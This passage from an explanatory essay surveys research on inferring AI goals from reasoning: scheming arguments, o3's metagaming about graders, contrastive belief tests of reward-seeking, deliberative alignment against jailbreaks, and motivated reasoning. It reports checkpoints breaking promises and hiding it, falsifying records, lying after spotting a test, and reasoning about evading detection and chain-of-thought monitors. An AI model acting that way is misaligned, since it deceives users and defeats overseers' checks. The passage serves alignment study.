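Observers recognized this sign only weakly. They entrusted 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among observers who had understood the rules very well, the difference was larger and significant (68.3% against 62.7%).

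Among people who instead paid to punish the cheat, whether they checked the price made no reliable difference to how much others trusted them or how much they returned. Punishment is harder to interpret because it can come from a sense of fairness or from spite, and either motive might make someone willing to pay any price.

People also adjusted their thinking when they knew others would learn about it. They checked the price of helping 78% of the time when the check was private and 69% when it was visible. Observers who reward a particular way of thinking may therefore get more of it from people whose goals haven't changed.

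### What an observer of an AI would need

Unlike these observers, someone studying an AI can give the same model the same problem thousands of times and change one detail at a time. To infer a goal from the model's thinking, they would have to measure what the model gives up by thinking, what it believes, and how hard the problem is when nothing important depends on it.

A researcher can easily misjudge how strongly a model is inclined to keep its thinking short, because the price of a token to the company running the model need not affect what the model does. Training may have penalized long answers, rewarded them indirectly or ignored their length. The researcher can avoid this problem by telling the model that each check will lower its score by a set number of points, then raising that number until the model stops checking. This measures the value of the check in points. The method works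 only if the model has scoring points as a goal, which the researcher would have to confirm first because the exam results give reason to doubt it.

Beliefs require a separate measurement. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, attempted this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, in a small grid world where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each position. They then split the expected loss from each action into two parts:

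Δ = R + I

R is the value the model lost by not taking the best action given its beliefs. I is the additional value it could have gained by knowing its situation exactly. On average over 3,194 decisions, R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while I rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values, but the beliefs estimated by the probes were less sharp afterwards. An observer who assumed the model was thinking to find out where it was would have misunderstood what the reasoning did.

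The estimate of the model's values is rough. After the model had reasoned, the estimate predicted the correct move out of four in new situations 45.2% of the time. It also assumes random errors, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies.

Okcu and colleagues also found that the length of the reasoning overstates how long the model was deciding. They interrupted the model at many points and made it choose an action immediately. In the median case, its preferred action stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Researchers studying deliberation should therefore measure when the preference settles as well as the total length.

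The length of reasoning can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the stakes. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was substantially longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start its reasoning on each question with each of these words. If a question about medicine makes a model begin with "Okay", the extra tokens may be mistaken for concern for the patient.

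To measure a problem's difficulty, a researcher could record how long the model takes on it when a mistake would harm nobody, and how close together it rates the options. They would then keep the problem the same and vary the size of the possible harm, its stated probability, and how much the model must give up to check. If an agent weighs these things and would take the risky plan without checking, it should be willing to give up more for a check when the harm is larger or more likely. If a model's checking follows this pattern, the researcher can estimate a range for the weight it puts on harm. If it checks just as often regardless of the probability of harm and what it must give up, the formula doesn't describe how it decides to think, and any weight calculated from its thinking time would be meaningless.

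## What models' reasoning about graders and rewards shows

What a model thinks about may be better evidence of its goals than how long it thinks. Researchers have paid particular attention to what models think about their own training and testing. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, usually another program that scores what the model does. A model with goals to hide would seem to have much more reason to think about the grader than a model whose only goal is to do its task.

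### The price of hiding a goal

AI safety researchers call an AI a "schemer" if it behaves well in training as a strategy to protect long-term goals its developers would want to change. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a schemer has to do thinking that other systems don't. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goals, and keep checking whether it could now escape human control and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must also plan the sabotage and keep its cover story consistent, which takes more thought than truthfully reporting what it did.

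To illustrate the cost, Carlsmith imagines a network that can do at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. Suppose it needs ten steps to decide to play along with training, and doesn't start on its task until it has decided. The decision then uses

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation it could have spent on the task. Against this, scheming might allow the network to have a simpler goal, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. But the saving would be small. By his estimate, a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. He guesses that the extra thinking matters more, though he calls the comparison hazy. A network might do this thinking in parallel with its task, or remember the conclusion instead of reaching it afresh each time.

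People who worry most about scheming tend to reply that it takes very little reasoning. A sophisticated model only has to recognize that avoiding modification now and gaining power later would better serve its goals. Carlsmith finds it plausible that deciding to play along takes this little reasoning, but less plausible that the repeated checks do. He compares a closely watched schemer to someone planning a crime in a police state, where the police keep setting traps and control much of what the person can find out.

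Even if scheming requires extra reasoning, training may not be sensitive enough to select against it. If the extra reasoning took up 0.1% of a 10,000-token chain of thought, it would be ten tokens, or about half a sentence. Carlsmith accepts that other differences, such as how much space developers give a model to reason in, could easily outweigh one this small. The argument is therefore a weak reason to expect training to remove schemers. It is more useful as a guide to what researchers should look for in a schemer's reasoning, as long as the schemer still has to do that reasoning. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that training might keep the conclusion "do well in training" and discard the goal that first led to it.

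### A clean record in ordinary training

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) discusses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 knows a lot about how AI systems are trained, can plan toward goals, and writes chains of thought long enough to plot a takeover. It sometimes games its training, for example by giving a final answer when it has no idea what the answer is. In 2022, the post's author might have thought there was a non-negligible chance that such a model would scheme. But R1's reasoning in ordinary training showed no sign of scheming, even in R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained without any pressure for the reasoning to look harmless.

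The author doesn't think pressure to keep reasoning short explains this. Suppose researchers put a short passage of scheming at the start of the model's reasoning, then trained it as much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with a mild penalty for length. The author is 75% confident that the scheming would remain after training.

The post offers other explanations. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, so the model must have learned most of what it knows about reasoning from human writing earlier in training. In that writing, people who try very hard to solve math problems are seldom secretly plotting something. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answers, so a harmless manner in one is likely to carry over to the other. And R1 was probably trying as hard as it could after ten of its roughly 10,000 training steps. It spent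 the remaining steps learning better ways to do math, which it could do without guessing how DeepSeek scored it.

These arguments lowered the author's probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate is for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, and it allows for whatever countermeasures developers might take. The odds of scheming fell from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, as if the evidence were nearly twice as likely without scheming as with it. The author hardly changed their view of vastly superhuman systems and still supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

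In the comments, one of the researchers who had studied OpenAI's model o3 objected to the post including o3 among the models whose reasoning looked free of scheming. The researcher had read the reasoning of a late checkpoint, a copy of the model that OpenAI saved during o3's training, before any safety training. That checkpoint tried to guess what the reward looked like "explicitly, at length, across environments, to a truly absurd degree".

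The post's author replied that these examples came from tests that encourage rule-breaking, whereas a schemer should scheme in ordinary settings too, and added the qualification "in regular training environments" to the post. The commenter pointed out that at least one test gave the model no goal or role. The model had found a document saying that a high score would stop its deployment. The author agreed that this was among the strongest evidence for scheming, but expected models to deceive less when a situation didn't draw attention to the possibility of deception.

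They also disagreed about what the clean record meant. The commenter thought no amount of thinking about rewards would lead R1 to scheme, because it had no hidden long-term goal to protect. If so, its clean record is weak evidence about future models that work on projects lasting months. The commenter added that the researchers had published nothing about what happened in OpenAI's ordinary training, and that this silence was not evidence that nothing had happened.

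### Thinking outside the game

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of that training run, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Its authors are Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. In tabletop games, players "metagame" when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the situation described to it.

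This is broader than recognizing a test, because the model need not decide whether it is in training, in a test or working for a real user. Its beliefs about the grader may also be wrong. Reasoning about a grader counts only if the task leaves out some of the relevant information about the grading. For example, it counts when a model told not to use code wonders whether anyone could detect code use, as the late checkpoint did. The checkpoint concluded that it had better obey because a monitor might see the code.

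Schoen and Nitishinskaya used an automated monitor to look for such reasoning in the model's chains of thought. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly recognized that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this part of training, though OpenAI hadn't trained the model on such tests. In tests of engineering ability, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense also increased. So models reason about graders even in tests that don't invite misconduct, although this is far from plotting.

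In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also began to search its surroundings for grading programs. It came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be overseeing it. A simple keyword search would have missed these words, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice them.

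One comparison changed only the consequences of the test. In the usual version, the model learns that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment; in the other, scoring below it will. Training greatly increased the model's reasoning about being evaluated in the first version but not in the second. By the value-of-computation formula, this could be because a model that would like both to answer correctly and to be deployed faces a conflict only in the first version, so thinking about the evaluation could change its answers only there. If that is right, the difference is a sign of what the model cares about. But the model may instead have learned to look for a trick whenever instructions reward failure.

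The amount of metagaming predicted the model's behavior poorly. In another test, a model fills out a survey about the powers it would like a future version of itself to have. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. During training, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but by the end it falsified the copy about as often as at the start. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Schoen, goes through one of these transcripts, in which the model correctly identifies the request as a disguised test of deception and then lies anyway.

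Safety training had different effects in different tests. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3:

- Metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%, in a test where the model may falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task.
- It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score blocks deployment, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- It fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the record-falsification test, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

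Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the last result is the success it appears to be. The model may have started behaving well for good reasons, or it may still be thinking about the grader without writing it down.

### Reward for its own sake, or for something else?

A model that wants to satisfy its grader might want reward for its own sake (a terminal goal) or as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). A schemer, for example, might want high scores so that nobody changes its real goals. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming may be hard to classify definitively as one or the other. Both kinds of model need to know what the grader rewards, so both have the same reason to think about it.

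Other evidence counts against a hidden plot in this model. The researchers found no instances of the villainous persona that some models adopt after training on bad behavior, and successful cheating in training remained very rare. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Schoen doubts that today's models are pursuing coherent long-term schemes and thinks they are mostly trying to satisfy graders. But a model with a long-term goal could behave the same way.

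One critic of the study offers a more innocent reading of its transcripts. The critic doubts that a model can tell what is "inside" a scenario, because that depends on what the prompt's author had in mind. Suppose Alice and Bob give a model the same task. Bob wants it to think about how he will judge the result, while Alice finds such thoughts suspicious. The model has only the text, so to decide whether to think about the grading, it has to infer what the author wanted, which already takes its reasoning outside the scenario.

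The critic's favorite example comes from a test of models' self-knowledge. The prompt shows the model a typical benchmark question and asks whether this text is part of a process by which developers oversee it. The late checkpoint tries to work out who wrote the question and what they meant, and to recall which dataset it came from. The critic also found the wording unclear, and had to look up the dataset's paper to find the official answer. The critic thought the model was doing what any careful reader would do. Schoen replied that the study included the transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can become, not to accuse the model of anything, and agreed that the concept needs a better definition.

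The critic is right about this example, and about any reasoning that aims to find out what a task means. But on an impossible coding task, the checkpoint also reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Working out what a grader wants can help a model understand an assignment, which is rarely true of predicting whether the grader will notice a workaround. In terms of the value of computation, an agent that would never cheat gains nothing from finding out whether anyone is watching, because the answer wouldn't change what it does. Reasoning about detection is therefore better evidence about a model's goals than reasoning about what the grader wants, unless the model does it out of habit.

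### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model is following its grader by changing what it believes the grader rewards and seeing whether its behavior changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with models from OpenAI and elsewhere. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

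The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that present a false claim as common knowledge. They couldn't just tell the model in the prompt what the grader wanted, because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. One set of documents describes how OpenAI's grader rewards code written in a certain style. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, never how AI systems respond, because otherwise the model could just copy the described behavior.

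Teaching a model only what the grader prefers was not enough to tell whether it was trying to please the grader or users. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favors a particular coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. A model told only about the grader could likewise infer that users support the grader, and write in the grader's preferred style to please them.

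The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader, G, rewards some behavior f, while the developer, D, prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is how often a copy does f, given the beliefs in brackets. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the developer. If its beliefs about the two make no difference, the gap is zero.

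In one test, the model can finish a coding task only with a tool that it has to promise a supervisor it won't use. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from o3's training, both without safety training. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing tasks at all costs. In about 300 trials per copy, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

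The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in the record-falsification test.

The documents didn't make the late checkpoint less honest. It had broken its promise about as often before it read anything about graders, so its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because both drew attention to promises. This side effect is one reason to compare two copies with each other instead of with the original.

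Højmark and colleagues also tested choices that have nothing to do with ethics, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, giving the copies different beliefs about the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two sides changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

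### Does the method find what it should?

Nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please, so the researchers also tested models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored it by 81 points when the documents put the grader in conflict with users. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

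Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for passing coding tests without supervising how they did it, and they had learned to edit the tests. The documents never mentioned this trick, but both models became more responsive to the grader's supposed taste in code:

| Model | Behavior | Gap before the training | Gap after the training |
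|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (early and late checkpoints) | Breaking a promise | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b (Redwood) | Style of code | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 (Redwood) | Style of code | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had already noticed that its version of Kimi K2.5 picked up cheating less readily than its version of gpt-oss-120b, which is consistent with the smaller change.

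The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that it isn't reward-seeking or that it never absorbed the beliefs. The method also compares only the authorities the researchers thought of, so the gap wouldn't show whether a model cares more about something else, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models.

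### Does talk about the grader predict behavior?

In some transcripts, the reasoning matches the behavior closely. In one example the researchers picked out, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers whether the grader would pass an honest admission that it couldn't finish, and concludes that the grader wouldn't, because the tests would fail. It then makes the promise, breaks it and doesn't tell the user.

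The main results don't test whether models that talk more about graders also have larger gaps. The nearest evidence is from separate tests, where the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without writing about the grader. The two checkpoints also talked about graders at almost the same rate, although the late one's gap on the promise task was nearly five times as large. Because these figures come from different tasks, they only suggest that how much a model talks about graders is a poor measure of how much graders influence its behavior.

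A model can also keep track of its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

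*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model might think about its overseers and then ignore what they want, or even act against it. And a reward-seeking model needn't metagame if the task tells it what the grader wants.

Researchers could test the connection directly by separating each copy's transcripts into those that mention the grader and those that don't, then calculating the gap for each group. If the gap were just as large in the transcripts that don't mention the grader, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss much of the reward-seeking. The researchers would have to compare similar tasks, since a model may mention the grader more often when a task is hard or its instructions are unclear.

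### From a topic to a goal

The transcripts still helped the researchers choose which belief to change, because they gave them more reason to suspect that beliefs about a grader mattered more than beliefs about users or developers. Schoen says in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that the work on reward-seeking grew out of puzzling transcripts in which the model correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned about it for pages and then chose the wrong answer. Højmark and colleagues chose coding tasks partly because they had seen models reason about how to pass coding tests.

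So a recurring topic is a good clue to what a model's behavior may depend on, but researchers have to change the model's beliefs about that topic to find out whether the behavior depends on it. The late checkpoint's promise-breaking would have looked the same if it had cared only about finishing tasks. But its behavior changed with its beliefs about the grader, so caring about finishing tasks can't be the whole explanation.

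The experiment doesn't show whether models seek reward as a terminal or an instrumental goal, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. A similar method might help separate them. One copy of a model could learn from documents that developers retrain models with low scores, and another that scores never affect retraining. A model that wanted high scores only to avoid being changed should care much less about the grader in the second case, while one that wanted high scores for their own sake should care just as much. This would work only if the model believed the documents, and the researchers expect that more capable models may notice planted beliefs.

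## Can training shape what a model thinks about?

OpenAI's o3 learned to reason about graders, and Qwen3 learned to think longer when it was trained in its quick mode. Both habits were unintended side effects of rewarding results. Developers can also shape a model's thinking on purpose, by training how long it thinks, what makes it think about a given subject, and which conclusions its thinking tends to favor.

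In the harm-check example, such training might change an agent's behavior without changing its goal. If a penalty on all thinking raised the cost of the check from 1 to 2, no agent in the example would run it, because the check is never worth more than 1.8. An agent with a weight of 1 would take the safe plan instead and still do no damage. But an agent with a weight of 0.3, which would have checked at a cost of 1, would now take the risky plan and cause harm one time in ten.

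Now suppose that the check costs 1 again, and that training pays the agent a bonus of 1.5 for running it, whatever the agent does afterwards:

| Weight on harm | Checks without the bonus | Checks with the bonus | Chance of harm without the bonus | Chance of harm with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | No | Yes | 10% | 0 |
| 0 | No | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The bonus prevents harm only if the agent's weight is between 0.04 and 0.24. An agent with a higher weight checks even without the bonus, while one with a lower weight checks to get the bonus but carries on even when it learns that the plan will hurt someone. Training an agent to ask a question can therefore help when its goal is too weak to make it ask, but not when the goal is missing.

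### Paying for shorter thinking

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of thought z earns

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here π(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after the reasoning, and π(y | x) is the probability without it. The difference between their logarithms measures how much the reasoning helped. The last term penalizes length, where l(z) is the number of tokens and γ is the penalty for each. The researchers set γ at 0.1, so ten extra tokens are worth adding only if they multiply the probability of the right answer by at least about 2.7.

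In each round of training, the model writes four chains of thought for every question. The researchers discard those that score below the average for that question and fine-tune the original model on the rest. The improved model then writes the chains for the next round. They ran five rounds on questions about science, common sense, math and logic, starting with 1,024 questions and working up to 4,096.

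Since the four chains are compared only with each other, the term for answering without reasoning is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training therefore favors the shortest chain that makes the right answer likely. The model can learn to skip reasoning only if one of the four chains happens to be very short.

The researchers compared their method with STaR, which fine-tunes a model on any reasoning that leads to a right answer. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, used 23% and 32% fewer tokens when trained with the researchers' method than with STaR, and were slightly more accurate. They also used 35% and 42% fewer tokens than the same models did before this training, when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason.

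The smaller model also learned to adapt the length of its reasoning. On questions it could answer without reasoning, its reasoning was shorter by half with the new reward and by about a third with STaR. For the larger model, the reduction on these questions was 36% with both methods, so the new reward made it write less overall without making it more selective.

De Sabbata and colleagues point out that the reward could measure any property a developer can quantify. In principle, it could favor reasoning that uncovers harm. In their experiments, it measured only the probability of the right answer, so the penalty would tend to remove reasoning about anything else.

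Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, gave a model an explicit choice. The first token of its response has to be one of three labels: NoThink for a quick answer, Short for brief reasoning, or Long for extended reasoning. A wrong answer earns nothing and a missing label loses 0.5. A correct answer of L tokens earns:

- 1.3 × 0.99984^L with NoThink
- 1.2 × 0.99994^L with Short
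- 1 with Long

NoThink gives the highest reward for answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those between about 800 and 3,000, and Long for anything longer. A correct NoThink answer of 256 tokens gets a reward of 1.25. So even if the model is certain to solve a problem by reasoning at length, its expected reward is higher if it answers quickly when the quick answer has more than an 80% chance of being right.

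An earlier version with only the labels Short and Long failed within 50 training steps. The model settled on one label, and the label had no effect on its reasoning. "Short" and "Long" responses both averaged about 1,000 tokens. In the new version, a NoThink answer counts as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens, and a Short answer if it comes after 3,000. The researchers also forced some early responses into each mode and slightly favored whichever labels the model was using too little. They switched from number puzzles, where extra thinking rarely turned a failed attempt into a correct answer, to competition math, where problems vary much more in difficulty.

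After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 78.2% of the problems on a standard math test, down from 79.6%, and used 41% fewer tokens. It chose NoThink for most of the easiest problems and Long for most of the hardest, although it was never given their difficulty ratings. It used 76% fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 12% fewer on the much harder AIME.

Neither method trains a model to think harder when more is at stake. Both reward all correct answers equally, apart from differences in length, so the model learns to match its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. To train a response to stakes, developers would have to reward some correct answers more than others and let the model see which ones carry the larger reward.

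### Teaching a model when to check for danger

Training can also link a subject to the situations that call for it. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
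2. It gives the model prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects responses whose chains of thought refer to those rules.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left, so that the model has to recall the rules by itself.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which another model that can read the rules helps to set the rewards.

Earlier methods used such rules only to label or grade examples, and the model had to infer the rules from those examples. In OpenAI's illustration, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The user disguises the request by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The model o1 decodes the message, notices the trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

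OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But o1 differs from those models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from reasoning about rules.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, first collected requests that had led two models to produce harmful content. They then showed each model the request again, along with its own reasoning, and asked for a safety review. The models recognized the danger in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of request, so they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't used it when they first answered.

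Their method, Safe Trigger, trains a model to start this review by itself. The training data has 30,000 examples, split equally among ordinary requests, openly harmful ones and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In the harmful and jailbreak examples, a marked safety analysis comes between the reasoning and the answer. It covers whether the request is dangerous and whether the reasoning took that into account, then gives guidance for the answer. The ordinary examples omit this analysis, so the model also learns when to leave it out.

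In a second stage, the model writes four responses to each of 20,000 new jailbreaks, and training teaches it to prefer high-scoring responses to low-scoring ones. A safe answer with the analysis scores highest, followed by a safe answer without it, an unsafe answer with it, and an unsafe answer without it. So the analysis itself raises the score, as in the harm-check example, but never enough for an unsafe answer to outscore a safe one.

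After training, the analysis appeared in nearly all responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks, and in almost none to ordinary requests. It occasionally appeared when a harmless request looked dangerous, but the model usually still answered. The table gives averages for four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It includes SafePath, an earlier method that makes a model begin its reasoning with a short safety phrase when a prompt seems harmful.

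| | Original models | SafePath | Safe Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 16.2% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 27.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | 3.5% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| Average score on general ability tests | 0.765 | 0.684 | 0.764 |

The analysis added little to the length of responses. The researchers compared only safe answers, because refusals are naturally shorter than detailed harmful ones. On harmful requests, the trained model's responses were slightly longer than the original's. On jailbreaks, they were shorter, because the original model often engaged with the attacker's story. On ordinary requests, the length hardly changed.

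Starting the right line of thought didn't guarantee the right answer. One of the 8-billion-parameter models wrote the analysis for nearly all jailbreaks, but still gave unsafe answers to 18% of the prompts in one set. The tests also covered only requests that were dangerous in themselves. A request to find the cheapest solvent looks harmless, and the purchasing agent would discover the danger to the village only by asking where the supplier's waste goes.

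### When reasoning makes advice less consistent

A model can also weigh its values in writing and then give advice that doesn't reflect them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this with 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. GPT-4o first rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then gave advice twice, once immediately and once after four written steps of reasoning. Other models judged which values the advice supported, and the researchers scored how well these judgments matched the ratings. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

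GPT-4o scored 0.4511 when it answered immediately and 0.4219 when it reasoned first. On a sample of about 500 situations, two of three other models also did worse with reasoning:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and concern for others' welfare. The researchers suggest that earlier training may have taught the model to give socially acceptable advice whatever it had considered.

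These results are a good reason not to assume that more reasoning makes a model act more in line with its values. They are weaker evidence against deliberative alignment, because the researchers only prompted the models to reason and didn't train them to apply any rules. The ratings may also be a poor standard, because a model that thinks carefully about someone's situation may have good reason to depart from its first impression of which values matter.

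### Reasoning toward a rewarded answer

A model that thinks about the right subject at the right time may still reason toward a conclusion it already favors. Byrnes explains that people engage in motivated reasoning because wanting a conclusion makes the thoughts leading to it more appealing. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that rewarding a language model for outcomes can produce something similar.

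Researchers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests, and the other four for recommending, respectively, a safe option, a risky option, an immediate payoff, and a larger but later payoff. They then tested each copy with a "constitution" in its prompt, a set of principles that called for the opposite of what that copy had learned.

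Over ten rounds of training, the copies followed their constitutions less and less. They still discussed the principles, but misread them or played down the conflict. One copy argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale of 1 to 5, and its ratings rose steadily during training. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the responses, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

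The copies with opposite training provide the best evidence. The copy that had learned to prefer safe options found reasons to avoid risks its constitution called for, and the copy that had learned to prefer risky options found reasons to take risks when its constitution called for caution. They started as the same model and answered the same kinds of question, so the difference must come from what training rewarded. A record of the topics they considered would have shown that both copies paid attention to their principles, but not that they were finding reasons not to follow them.

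### Was the goal set before the thinking began?

In one sense, the answer was decided before the model reasoned, because training had ended before the tests started and any preference it created was already in the network. But the reasoning might still have been able to change the answer. In four of the five settings, the test prompt told the model to say what it thought the correct response was before it went through the principles. Giving an answer first can lead a model to defend it, so part of the increase in motivated reasoning may be due to the prompt. The prompt for harmful requests had no such instruction, and motivated reasoning increased there too. It also usually increased when Howe and Carroll simply told the other copies of the model to follow the constitution, although the trend was less smooth.

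In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked inside three small open models just before they began to reason. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favors answer A. If the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they classed its reasoning as motivated. They used only cases in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

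Their probes used the model's internal activity, before it had written a word, to partly predict whether it would switch. Given one case where the model would switch and one where it wouldn't, the probes correctly picked the one where it would 65–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a narrower version of the task, they did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after it had read the complete reasoning.

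The researchers used another probe to identify which answer the hint had favored. For one model and one set of questions, it was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. They take this as a sign that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

A model that picks the hinted answer first and then writes a justification would produce these results. But the early probes could instead be detecting that the model doesn't know the answer, which would make it easy to sway even if it hasn't chosen one yet. The predictions are also far from perfect, so the reasoning may still affect the answer. In the grid world that Okcu and colleagues studied, the model's preferred action typically didn't settle until about halfway through its reasoning. A hint about one question is also very different from a goal that training has built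 into a model.

The two copies with opposite attitudes to risk would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take reasoning written by the cautious copy, give it to the risk-taking copy as if it were its own, and ask for an answer. If the risk-taking copy still recommended the risky option, its preference wouldn't depend on its reasoning, and developers would have to change the preference itself. If it recommended the safe option, the preference must work by steering the reasoning, and training that steered the reasoning differently might be enough.

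### The case for training a reviewer

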